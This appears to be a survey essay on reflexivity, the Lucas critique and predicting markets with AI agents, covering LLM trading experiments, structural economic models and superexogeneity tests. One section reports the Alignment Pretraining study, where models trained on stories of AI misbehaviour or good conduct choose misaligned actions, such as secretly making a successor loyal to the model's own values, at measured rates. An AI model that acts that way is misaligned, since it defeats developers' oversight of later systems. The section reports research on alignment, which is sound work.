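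The condition that R has no jumps may fail in markets with a few large AI agents. Suppose one big buying agent stops ordering whenever the published forecast is above 110, so that the price is 120 after any forecast up to 110 and 100 after any higher one. Every forecast is then wrong. Thousands of buyers with different cut-offs would smooth out the jump, but thousands of copies of one model might not. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studies a whole economy under uncertainty and finds that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

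A recent paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. It draws on performative prediction, a branch of machine learning about predictions that change the data they predict, and proves that statistically accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect events. With the large buying agent, a forecaster could alternate between 110 and a figure just above it. The price would alternate between 120 and 100, and her forecasts would be right on average, though each would miss by about 10. That standard may suit someone who makes thousands of predictions, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen after one particular announcement.

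Grunberg and Modigliani's argument also works for attribution claims about the present. Take the overpriced firm again, with b at 0.5, and suppose that investors reduce their error by a quarter of a point for every point of earnings the analyst blames on overpricing. If she announces 10, the error and the extra earnings both fall to 7.5, and she is wrong. If she announces 8, both fall to 8, and she is right. So the question "how much of these earnings does overpricing cause?" has two correct answers, 8 if she publishes that figure and 10 if she publishes nothing. A correct public claim is therefore possible even when agents react to a prediction, which is the objection Trivedi and colleagues raise, but the analyst needs a good estimate of how people will respond to her.

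### Is the theory too loose to test?

A theory in which markets sometimes correct their errors and sometimes amplify them can fit almost any price chart. Soros largely concedes this. He calls his approach rudimentary and says that both his theory and the efficient market theory are pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards. He thinks his gives better explanations and predictions, and offers his investment record as support. But Capital Gains' *George Soros' Theory of Reflexivity* mentions a paper from the investment firm AQR arguing that Soros's returns were negative after subtracting what simple trend-following would have earned. If that is right, his record is evidence that trends persist, which several theories besides reflexivity would also explain.

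Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*, turns part of the theory into something an experiment can check. In the experiments he describes, six people repeatedly forecast a price, and a formula sets the price from their average forecast. In one version the feedback is positive:

price = 60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60) + a small random shock

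The other version, with negative feedback, replaces the first plus sign with a minus. In both versions, 60 is the only forecast that comes exactly true if everyone makes it. But if everyone forecasts 81 under positive feedback, the price is about 80, so they are almost right and have little reason to change their minds. Under negative feedback the price would be about 40, and they would quickly learn that their forecast was wrong.

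That is roughly what happened. With negative feedback, the price reached 60 within five or six periods. With positive feedback, the participants agreed within two or three periods, but on the wrong price, and the market kept swinging around 60 without settling. In a related experiment built to resemble a stock market, the price rose above 900, more than 15 times what the asset was worth, before crashing. These results support Soros on bubbles, but they also narrow his claim to cases where positive feedback is strong enough for shared errors to last, which in the share-price example means b close to 1. Soros says there would be no reflexivity without human error, but when b is that close to 1, a very small error is enough.

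Hommes can explain the different price paths with a model in which people switch between a few simple forecasting rules depending on which has worked best recently. This is good evidence for the feedback loop, but it doesn't support Soros's stronger claim that people's errors are unpredictable in principle, because the model succeeds by predicting them. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, side with Soros. They argue that many of current theory's failures come from assuming away Knightian uncertainty, and they propose models that allow for it. However, the more uncertainty a model allows for, the harder it is to show that the model is wrong.

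### Language models in a reflexive market

Soros asked whether a stock-trading program counts as a "thinking participant". He left the question open, but remarked that language, emotions and culture give humans richer inner lives. To take part in the reflexive loop, a program only has to form an estimate of the market and act on it in a way that moves the market.

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into the stock-market experiment that Hommes describes. Six models forecast next period's price, and today's price is their average forecast plus a dividend of 3, all divided by 1.05. If they all forecast 60, the price is 60, which is what the asset is worth. If they all forecast 102, the price is 100. The researchers ran each market for 50 periods and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row.

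They tested 15 models, none of them among the strongest available today. With six copies of the same model in a market, four models always produced bubbles and another did so in 40% of runs. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. The earlier study *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) found that markets of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 converged towards the correct price even under positive feedback, though more slowly than under negative feedback. So evidence that one generation of models keeps markets stable may not apply to the next.

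The results for mixed markets matter more for attribution. Saxena and colleagues put six different models together and ran the market 50 times, changing only the random seed. About half of the runs produced bubbles, although only two of the six models produced them when trading solely with copies of themselves. This makes it hard for a regulator to say which model caused a particular bubble, because the same six models under the same rules produced no bubble in about half the runs. A researcher could replace one model and rerun the market many times to measure how much that model raises the chance of a bubble, whereas a market outside the laboratory runs only once. The experiment would support a sound claim about the model's effect in this mix, but it wouldn't explain why one run had a bubble and the next one didn't.

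A model's effect on a market also depends on the other models in it. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini each produce steady prices in markets made up only of their own copies. When Saxena and colleagues placed each of them with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that always produces bubbles, both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash reasoned about what the other forecasters would do and earned 535.5 points per period out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1. But Gemini-3-Flash made the price swings larger, and GPT-5 Mini made them smaller. Someone who had tested each model only with its own copies would have expected both to calm the market. Saxena and colleagues call the switch adaptation, but nobody retrained the models during the experiment, so one could equally say that each followed a single strategy of forecasting in whatever way had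 worked for recent prices.

### Telling a model about reflexivity

A published theory can change a market only by changing what participants believe. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) tested whether Soros's theory changes the forecasts of language models. Park asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro to predict whether the main US stock index would rise or fall in the following month. The test covered 72 months around the dot-com bubble and 72 around the 2008 financial crisis, with dates and price levels removed so that the models couldn't just recall what happened. All four prompts described the stages of a boom and bust, so no model was entirely without Soros's ideas. Beyond that description, one prompt gave only past prices, another added company earnings, another added an explanation of reflexivity, and the fullest added an account of how reflexivity works at each stage.

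The table shows the percentage of months in which the model predicted the right direction.

| Model and length of price history | Prices only | Full theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 60 months | 52.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 60 months | 54.9 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 months | 56.2 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5, 36 months | 54.9 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 36 months | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 months | 56.2 | 56.9 |

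Park considers the differences between models informative in themselves, because the same theory may interact with each model's existing assumptions about markets. The differences could also be mostly due to chance. The largest improvement, for GPT-5 with 60 months of history, is nine more correct months out of 144, and the average change across the six rows is less than one percentage point.

The experiment also leaves out the feedback from forecasts to prices. The models were outside observers of a reflexive market whose prices were decades old, so their forecasts couldn't affect those prices. The experiment therefore can't show how to attribute an outcome in a market that the models help to move. It does give weak evidence about the first half of the process, in which a theory changes participants' forecasts. Park found that the theory sometimes made models pessimistic too early, because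 they recognised an overpriced market but couldn't tell when prices would fall. If many trading systems had the same theory in their prompts, they might all sell early and end the boom they had used the theory to identify.

### Writing about AI that shapes later AI

Developers train new AI systems on much of what people write about how AI systems behave, so a claim that AI systems deceive their users could help produce systems that do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words).

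The researchers trained four versions. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two used ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems misbehaved in one version's documents and behaved well in the other's. The researchers gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the misaligned one. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The invented documents covered some of the same scenarios, so the researchers kept others out of the documents as a fairer test.

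| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Good stories had a large effect, which carried over to the held-back questions. Extra bad stories raised misaligned choices by six points in the situations they described and not at all elsewhere. The best evidence that existing writing about AI does harm therefore comes from the filtered model, which chose the misaligned action 18 points less often than the ordinary model on the held-back questions. But the filter removed over 9% of the original text, including negative stories about other nonhuman intelligent beings, so discussion of AI may not account for the whole gap.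 The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary between training runs.

With those reservations, the researchers can make a causal claim that would be hard to make about a market. They controlled the training text and could compare models that differed in little else, so they can attribute much of the difference to the text. They can't say how the full loop behaves, because they invented the added documents and nobody trained a further generation on reports about the resulting models. The loop would also run across generations, because a claim about today's system can alter only the training of its successors.

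Developers train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the benefit of the good stories lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on those stories picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the effect of the bad stories reversed, and the model trained on extra accounts of misbehaviour was now less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to remove in later training. So an investigator who publishes a finding that an AI system deceived its users can't yet tell whether the report will make later systems trained on it more or less deceptive.

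## The structural reply: model how agents will respond

Lucas thought people's reactions could sometimes be predicted, which matters because an investigator who can't tell how others will react to her findings can hardly predict anything. Anyone who knew his function θ(λ) could predict what people would do under a policy nobody had tried. Economists who followed him reasoned that people change their strategies because their goals and constraints stay the same. A seller who wants profit and pays 80 to produce a case of paper has the same goal and the same cost after the buyer changes. An analyst who can find both can work out the seller's new strategy.

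### Predicting a price nobody has charged

The procedure has three steps, and the paper market can illustrate them. The analyst begins by specifying what the agent wants and what limits it. Say that a selling agent wants the highest expected profit from each enquiry. It knows that the buyer becomes steadily less likely to accept as the price rises, and that the buyer always refuses once the price reaches some limit L. If each case costs the seller c, its expected profit at price p is proportional to (p − c)(L − p), so the best price is halfway between cost and limit:

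p = (L + c) / 2

Next, she uses behaviour under the old regime to estimate the seller's cost, which she can't observe. The old buyer had a limit of 120, and the seller charged it 100. A profit-maximising seller would do that only if its cost were 80.

Finally, she solves the seller's problem again for the new regime. The new buyer's limit is 132, so the best price is now 106, whereas someone relying on past prices would have predicted 100. The same calculation works for buyers the firm never used. One with a limit of 110 would have paid 95 but would have walked away more often. The finance director needs this kind of answer to know whether a different agent would have done better.

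But suppose the seller doesn't maximise anything and simply adds 25% to its cost. It would also charge 100 when its cost is 80, but it would keep charging 100 to the new buyer. Both descriptions fit the old price, so the analyst needs other evidence to choose between them, such as a change in the seller's cost. If the cost rose to 88 while the old buyer was still in place, a profit-maximising seller would charge 104 and one that adds 25% would charge 110. Without such evidence, her prediction of 106 is no more reliable than her guess about what the seller is trying to do.

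### Simulated agents that learn

Finding one seller's best response takes a line of algebra, but the problem quickly becomes impossible to solve by hand when many agents trade with one another for years. An alternative is to simulate the agents and use machine learning to let them find good strategies by trial and reward.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) models how agents respond to income tax. In its main simulation, four or ten agents with different skills gather resources, trade them and build houses for income. Each agent's reward rises with its money, though each extra unit adds less, and falls with the work it does. A simulated planner sets tax rates at the start of each of ten tax years, shares the revenue equally, and learns which rates produce the best outcome for society. Training the planner and agents together is unstable, because every change in taxes changes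 what the agents should do. The researchers therefore exposed the agents to highly random taxes first, so that they learned how to behave at many rates before the planner began to optimise.

In a simple one-round economy, the planner learned roughly the taxes given by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. In one four-agent version of the richer economy, it beat that formula by 8% on a measure of total welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and by 12% on a measure that combines equality with productivity. It did so even though the agents learned ways to reduce their tax bills.

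Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", since agents and planner adapt to each other. That is true inside the simulation, where nobody uses behaviour under old taxes to predict behaviour under new ones. It is true because the researchers chose the agents' goals themselves and so skipped the second step, in which an analyst estimates goals from what real people do. Lucas was criticising inferences from data about an actual economy, and The AI Economist makes none. Its recommendations carry over to real taxpayers only if they resemble the simulated ones, and Zheng and colleagues warn in a disclaimer against applying their conclusions to any real economy.

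Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) generalise the design in *ADAGE* and make a weaker claim, that it "helps mitigate" the critique. An outer layer chooses the policy, and agents in an inner layer respond to it. Many earlier simulations gave agents fixed rules, which a researcher had to rewrite or retrain whenever the policy changed. Agents in ADAGE learn a strategy that takes the policy as an input, so they can respond to new tax rates immediately.

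The outer layer can also adjust hidden features of the agents, instead of taxes, until the simulated outcomes match real ones, such as market prices. This supplies the estimation step that the AI Economist lacks, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two paper sellers. A simulation in which sellers set prices 25% above their costs could match last year's prices perfectly and still be wrong about how real sellers will treat a new buyer.

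### What a successful agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Such a model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities, so it can be used to predict what would happen if someone altered one of them.

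In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a single decision and receives a payoff. Before the agent decides, someone may change the environment by setting a variable to a certain value or shifting its values in some regular way, and may choose at random between several such changes. Richens and Everitt show that if we know the agent's best decision under every possible mixture of these changes, we can reconstruct the full causal model of everything that affects its payoff. This holds for almost all tasks of this kind, except a few with finely tuned numbers and those where one decision is always best. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, we get an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out what to do after any such change.

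The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan give a numerical example in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. An agent scores a point for correctly guessing whether a delivery will be on time. On dry days, deliveries are on time with probability 0.7, but an investigator doesn't know this. She tells the agent that with probability q tomorrow will be an ordinary dry day, and that otherwise she will make the delivery late herself. The agent should guess "on time" as long as 0.7q is above 0.5, so it switches to "late" when q falls below 5/7. By varying q, she can find this switching point and divide 0.5 by it to get 0.7, without watching any deliveries. If she does the same for wet days and gets 0.1, she also learns that the weather affects deliveries.

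This theorem is impressive, but it gives an outside observer limited help, because the observer has to see the agent's decisions under an enormous range of changes. Anyone who could see those decisions would already know a great deal about how the agent behaves in new regimes, which is the knowledge Lucas's economist lacked. AI agents are easier to study this way than households, because a developer can run a copy of an agent through thousands of artificial situations.

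The investigator also learns about deliveries, not about what the agent wants. Richens and Everitt assume that we know the agent's goal and use its behaviour to discover its environment. The structural procedure instead assumes that we know the environment and uses the agent's behaviour to discover its goal or costs. If we know neither the goal nor the environment, several combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour. For example, an agent that scored two points for a correct "late" and one for a correct "on time" would also switch at 5/7 if about 93% of dry-day deliveries were on time.

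Agents can also be wrong about their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which proves a related result, distinguishes how the environment actually works from how the agent believes it works. Its main method recovers the actual workings. Recovering something like the agent's beliefs requires assuming that the agent acts almost optimally given those beliefs. Predicting what a mistaken seller will charge requires knowing the seller's beliefs, including the false ones.

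Markets raise a more basic difficulty, because Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. That holds for a weather forecaster but not for a large buyer. Richens and Everitt expected that later work could drop the assumption, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version of their result for agents that do affect their surroundings. But when Ceriscioli and Mohan apply their method to several agents in the earlier workshop paper, they hold all but one agent's strategy fixed. That would mean testing the new buyer against sellers who never respond to it. Richens and Everitt point out that many methods for discovering causes from data assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others, which amounts to assuming that the system contains no agents.

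### Learned models under untried policies

Perhaps a flexible enough neural network could learn to predict the effects of a new policy without anyone specifying goals. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) tested this with a benchmark of eight simulated economies. Each is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a type of structural model that many central banks use. In these models, households and firms plan ahead, and prices adjust to balance supply and demand. The largest is a 230-variable model from the European Central Bank (ECB).

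Xu trained several kinds of network on data from one policy to predict the next quarter from the current one and the upcoming shocks. Xu then changed the policy rule and measured the prediction error. For comparison, Xu trained the same networks on an equal amount of data from the structural model under a range of policies. The table gives the results for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The errors are relative to how much each variable normally varies. Under the old policy, the errors ranged from roughly 0.004 to 0.08 across the networks.

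| Change of policy | Error after training on the old policy | Error after training on many simulated policies |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper entry for new firms | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Higher carbon tax | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger control of public debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Central bank reacts more to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
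| Central banks react to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Central bank reacts more to inflation (ECB model) | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first four policies move the economy to conditions that the old data don't contain, and the network fails badly. The other four keep it close to familiar conditions, and the errors are much smaller. A central bank that reacts twice as strongly to inflation gives everybody in the model a reason to change strategy, yet the network trained on the old policy still does fairly well. So the large errors seem to come mostly from unfamiliar conditions. A change of strategy alone caused much smaller errors, at least over the single quarter the networks had to predict.

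The benchmark is weak evidence about whether structural models are better guides to real economies. The structural model generated the test data, so it was correct by construction. The second training set also covered the policies in the test, so the network never had to predict the effects of a policy unlike any in its training data. Xu acknowledges both points and adds that the experiment can't separate the value of economic theory from the value of more varied data. If the theory is wrong, the data it generates can be "confidently wrong" too. Xu also tested a standard simplification of the correct model of the first economy on extreme shocks. Its error was about 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a basic neural network. Any structural model of a real economy is likely to be a rougher approximation than this simplified model.

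The economists Arpit Gupta (writing as arpitrage) and Imas reached a more hopeful conclusion about learned models in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*. They trained a transformer on data from a simulated New Keynesian economy, a small model of output, inflation and interest rates in which prices adjust slowly. They tested it on an economy with settings it hadn't seen. Its forecasts over 50 periods followed the true paths closely, though they slightly underestimated the most extreme peaks and drops. A linear reduced-form model of the sort Lucas criticised had about ten times the mean squared error.

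The transformer did less well at tracing the effects of a single shock, such as a surprise change in interest rates. Its predictions generally started in the right direction and at roughly the right size, but then swung back and forth too much and sometimes had the wrong sign. arpitrage and Imas conclude that the model hadn't fully learned how the economy works and that the Lucas critique still applies, though with less force than in the 1970s.

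They added an important qualification after readers commented. The transformer had received the new economy's parameters and shocks as inputs, so it already had the information the structural procedure has to estimate. They ran a second experiment in which it received only output, inflation and interest rates, and it still clearly outperformed a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a system whose state is partly hidden. This test is fairer, but it still covers only one family of simulated economies.

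Both experiments suggest that a learned model can work under a new regime when its training data include similar ones. A real economy has a single history with few regimes, but a researcher studying AI agents could produce many more by running the agents against hundreds of different buyers. The data would be useful to the extent that agents in the laboratory change strategy as deployed agents do, and the owners of deployed agents may also step in.

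### Deep parameters that moved

Economists can use historical data to check whether a parameter is really deep. In October 1979 the US Federal Reserve, under its new chairman Paul Volcker, changed how it ran monetary policy. If an economic model's parameters are policy-invariant, estimates of them from before and after that date should agree. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, ran this test with data from 1966 to 1997.

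Estrella and Fuhrer compared two kinds of model of inflation and output. The forward-looking models were derived from theories of optimising households and firms with rational expectations, and were supposed to survive a change of policy. The backward-looking models used only past values, so they were the type Lucas had warned about. For each model, Estrella and Fuhrer calculated how likely a shift as large as the observed one would be if the true parameters had never moved. When they compared the years up to 1979 with later years, the probability was 0.35 for the backward-looking model, which gave no sign of a shift. For the simplest forward-looking model, it was less than one in a hundred trillion. A more flexible version that allowed for persistent shocks did better, but its probability was still only 0.0015.

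When Estrella and Fuhrer let the data choose the date of the break, the backward-looking equations also showed signs of instability (p = 0.019), although the forward-looking ones did far worse. The simplest forward-looking model failed solely because the average levels of inflation and output had shifted. It had only four parameters for inflation and output together and had hardly fitted the data to begin with. Its predictions of inflation were negatively correlated with actual inflation in both periods. This is strong evidence against those models but much weaker evidence against the structural procedure, which someone could carry out with a better model.

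It does show that deriving an equation from optimising behaviour doesn't make its parameters policy-invariant. Estrella and Fuhrer give two reasons why such a model can fail. It may be wrong about the goals or constraints of households and firms, as an analyst would be if she assumed that the seller that adds 25% was maximising profit. Or it may be wrong about how they form expectations. A selling agent might aim to maximise profit and have a cost of 80, but take three months to notice that the buyer has changed. An analyst who knew its goal and cost but assumed it would notice immediately would have the right deep parameters and still predict the wrong price for those three months.

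### Agents who expect the advice

The procedure has another problem, even if the analyst has the goals right. When she estimates the seller's cost, she assumes that the seller expects the old buyer to stay, but she is doing the work because the firm may replace that buyer. If sellers have rational expectations, they know that firms commission such studies and sometimes act on them, so the prices she is using should already reflect the chance of a new buyer. Wallace and Sargent (1974) recognised the difficulty early on in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Economic Policy*, and Sargent (1984) acknowledged in *Autoregressions, expectations, and advice* that it was an internal contradiction in the approach he had helped to develop.

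The contradiction can produce wrong numbers. Suppose the seller must fix its price for a year and thinks there is an even chance that the firm will switch to the new buyer at once. It expects a limit of 126, halfway between 120 and 132, so it charges 103. An analyst who thinks the seller expects the old buyer to stay will infer a cost of 86 instead of the true 80. When the new buyer arrives, she will predict a price of 109, but the seller will charge 106.

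The analyst can fix the model by adding the seller's beliefs about a possible switch, and can then estimate the true cost of 80. But her advice to the firm changes the chance of a switch, and a fully rational seller would have foreseen that too. Some theories of policy go further and assume that everyone in the model, including the government, has the same beliefs. *Evolution and Intelligent Design* (Sargent 2008) discusses this assumption. If the government already believes whatever an economist believes, it is hard to see what she could usefully tell it.

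The size of the error depends on how likely the agents thought the change was. If the seller had thought the switch had a one-in-twenty chance, it would have charged 100.3 and the analyst would have predicted 106.3, which is close enough for most purposes. The puzzle is therefore most serious for policies that people have discussed for years. It may be less serious for some AI agents than for people. A selling agent can't have allowed for the new buyer in particular if its training ended before anyone proposed that buyer and nobody has told it of the plan since, although it may have learned that firms sometimes upgrade their software.

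### What stays fixed in a language-model agent?

The selling agent in these examples had a cost and wanted profit. If the agent is a language model, it is less clear what its deep parameters would be. A good candidate should stay the same when the regime changes and be enough to work out the agent's new strategy.

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, combine with the agent's instructions and tools to determine its strategy, meaning how likely it is to give each reply after any sequence of offers. The weights don't change when a new buyer appears, at least until somebody updates the model. The analyst can run the model against that buyer and record what it charges, without a theory of its objectives. But treating the weights as deep parameters assumes that the strategy won't change, which is the assumption Lucas objected to.

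Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, make a similar assumption about people. They trained a program on household-level data to copy households' decisions, then placed these simulated households in a structural model of the rest of the economy. The simulated and observed distributions of consumption overlapped by 94.9%, and forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital one year ahead were within 0.8% of the actual figures. The simulated households react when their circumstances change, but only as households did under the old policies. Mi and colleagues also tested a change in government borrowing, and their model reproduced some of the short-run effects that an established economic model predicts. This partial agreement between the two models doesn't show that either is right about a policy nobody has tried.

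The training objective is a deeper candidate, because it can stay the same while the weights change. Kenton and colleagues' idea that a system and its training process together form an agent fits this view. The objective works best for a pricing program that its owner retrains each month to maximize profit, since an economist would put that same profit in the model. A general-purpose language model learns both by predicting text and by earning rewards on many other tasks, and nobody could derive a price for paper from that mixture. Developers also train most such models in broadly similar ways, yet the models behaved very differently in Saxena and colleagues' stock-market experiment.

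The prompt looks most like a statement of preferences, because it is where an owner would normally tell the agent to maximise profit, but it is also the easiest thing to change. If the new buyer accepts almost any second offer, the seller's owner can add a line about that to the prompt the same afternoon. Telling a language model to maximise profit also doesn't make it a profit-maximiser, and such agents often depart from the strategies game theory would predict from their stated goals.

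The remaining option is to model the company that runs the AI system rather than the system itself. The company's costs and its wish for profit will probably outlast any particular model or prompt. Its strategy then includes when to rewrite the prompt, retrain the system or buy another one. This is ordinary economics with AI as one of the company's tools, and it has the usual weakness that companies may not maximise profit either.

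The best candidate depends on how far ahead the analyst is looking. To predict next week's paper price, she might do well to rent the model that the sellers use, guess at their prompts, and run it against the new buyer. Running it against the old buyer too would give her a direct estimate of what the swap changed. For next year's price, the sellers' current weights and prompts will matter much less. She will need to know what the sellers' owners want, how soon they will notice the new buyer, and what they will do about it.

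## The empirical reply: test how much relationships shift

An analyst who works out the sellers' new strategy from their owners' goals assumes the strategy will change enough to matter. If it barely changes, she can skip that work and rely on last year's prices. Lucas's argument doesn't show how large the change will be, so many economists try to measure it, one relationship and one policy at a time.

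The economists Lucas criticised took this view early on. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how Keynesian model-builders such as Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder doubted that changes in people's behaviour explained why inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s. Some tried to test whether behaviour had shifted when policy did. Lucas didn't object in principle. He and Sargent later wrote that whether a particular model still holds after a change of policy is an empirical question.

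### The superexogeneity test

Researchers have mostly run these tests on the demand for money, the amount of cash and bank deposits that people choose to hold. People hold less money when interest rates are high, because they could earn more elsewhere. Suppose their holdings depend on the rate they expect next quarter, falling by 4% for each percentage point. Under the old policy, half of any rise in the rate lasts into the next quarter, so after a one-point rise people expect half a point and cut their holdings by 2%. If the central bank changes its policy so that 90% of a rise lasts, the same one-point rise cuts holdings by 3.6%. The measured effect of interest rates has nearly doubled, although people's preferences are the same.

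To look for such a shift, an economist fits two equations, one for how the policy variable behaves (here, how much of a rate rise carries over) and one for how people respond to it. If the policy equation changes at some date and the response equation doesn't, the response was policy-invariant for that change. The interest rate is then *superexogenous* for the response equation, provided she can also estimate the response properly without using the policy equation, a condition known as weak exogeneity. In a common version of the test, she adds a variable to both equations that is 0 before the date and 1 afterwards. If it is statistically significant in both, she rejects superexogeneity, which counts as evidence for Lucas.

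Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, state the requirement formally. Let φ₁ be the numbers in the response equation and φ₂ the numbers in the policy equation. Then

∂φ₁/∂φ₂ = 0 for every φ₂ in a class C

Here C is a set of possible policy changes, and the condition means that no change in C alters the response. Hendry and Santos point out that no relationship is invariant to every possible change, so C always has limits. An equation that held through the interest-rate changes of the 1980s has passed the test for changes of that kind, but it might still fail if a government abolished cash.

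### Money demand barely moved

Carlo Favero and David Hendry published an influential test in 1992, and Farmer explains its logic in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?* (2002). Favero and Hendry's money-demand equation included expected inflation, so a shift in how the authorities supplied money should have changed the equation too. They found a break in the money-supply process, but a single money-demand equation fitted the whole period. They concluded that people's expectations weren't rational.

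In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper between 1976 and 1990, a total of 513 citations. They recorded whether each article was theoretical or empirical, and whether it discussed the critique in substance, mentioned it in passing or took it for granted. They found virtually no evidence that supported the critique, and several studies that rejected it for particular relationships. This is mostly a finding about what economists had tested and how good their tests were.

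Hendry and Santos later applied an automated version of the test to British holdings of cash and current-account deposits from 1964 to 1989. They used a computer to find quarters in which spending, inflation or interest rates behaved unusually, rather than choosing a date themselves. They then checked whether the same quarters disturbed the money-demand equation. A strict threshold picked out ten quarters, and adding them to the equation made no significant difference. A looser threshold picked out 37, and the test just rejected superexogeneity at the 5% level. Hendry and Santos suspect this was partly because so many additions left too little data, and they see minimal evidence of a shift. *On Stability of Money Demand Model in Pakistan* found no shift in data for 1972 to 2018.

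Hendry suggests that people keep the same strategy when the regime changes because they forecast with simple rules, such as expecting next quarter's interest rate to equal this quarter's. In the earlier example, people who did this would cut their holdings by 4% after a one-point rise under either policy. Hendry thinks sensible people might prefer such a rule to a sophisticated model because its forecasts recover quickly when the economy changes in a way nobody foresaw.

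Farmer gives two other explanations. People might use rules of thumb only for a while after a policy change, until they have learned how the new policy works. Or the economy may have several equilibria, like the paper market that could settle at 100 or 106. The expected link between policy and behaviour can then vanish even if everyone is rational. All three explanations fit a test that finds no shift, but they imply different things about the future. If people are still learning, the relationship will eventually shift, and an analyst who relied on the test would make wrong predictions.

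### Shifts too small to notice

Lucas could also be right about the mechanism while its effects are too small to see. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tested this by simulating economies in which people have rational expectations and know the central bank's rule. Relationships in such an economy must shift when the rule changes. Rudebusch took the changes from published estimates of how the US Federal Reserve had behaved. By one estimate, it raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in 1960–79 and by 1.53 points in 1987–97. (He increased these responses to 1.1 and 2.1, because his method needs an economy that is stable under both rules.)

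Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under the early rule and 120 under the later one. Rudebusch then fitted equations that used only past values, as Lucas's opponents had done, and tested for a break at the date the rule changed. Such a test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Across 18 combinations of rules, equations and degrees of forward-looking behaviour, the test detected the real shift in a median of 6% of simulations and at most 15.8%.

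Rudebusch argues that the shifts were small. Output in his model responds only weakly to interest rates, as most estimates suggest it does in reality, so even a large change in how the central bank sets rates has limited effects. When he roughly doubled that sensitivity, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4%. He also measured how strongly past inflation fed into current inflation by summing four coefficients. In the model where this sum varied most, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.90 depending on how the central bank set rates.

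He calls that variation modest, and one-off shocks did have similar effects. The variation matters more for lasting disturbances. If something pushed inflation up by one point every quarter and output stayed the same, inflation would eventually be 3.6 points higher with a sum of 0.72 and 10 points higher with a sum of 0.90.

Rudebusch also left out changes in the equations' constants, while noting that the critique obviously applies to them. That is a large omission, because only the constant changed in the Phillips-curve example when average inflation rose. His simulations are good evidence that people's responses to ups and downs can look stable through a real change of policy, but they can't show that the average outcome will stay the same.

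### Modest interventions

Rudebusch warns that an equation which survived past changes may fail under a policy unlike any of them. An adviser therefore needs a way to tell whether a proposed action is too unusual. Leeper and Zha (2003) offer one in *Modest policy interventions*. In their model, the central bank switches at random between a regime of slow money growth and one of fast growth. People know that it switches but can't observe the current regime, so they infer it from past money growth. The model also avoids the contradiction Sargent acknowledged, since the people in it know that policy can change.

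An action by the central bank then has two effects. The direct effect is what would happen if everyone were sure the regime was the same as before. The expectations-formation effect, which Lucas worried about, is what happens because people revise their view of the regime. Leeper and Zha divide the direct effect by its normal standard deviation and call an action *modest* if the result is well below two. After a modest action, people have little reason to think the regime has changed, so a relationship fitted to data from that regime should still predict well.

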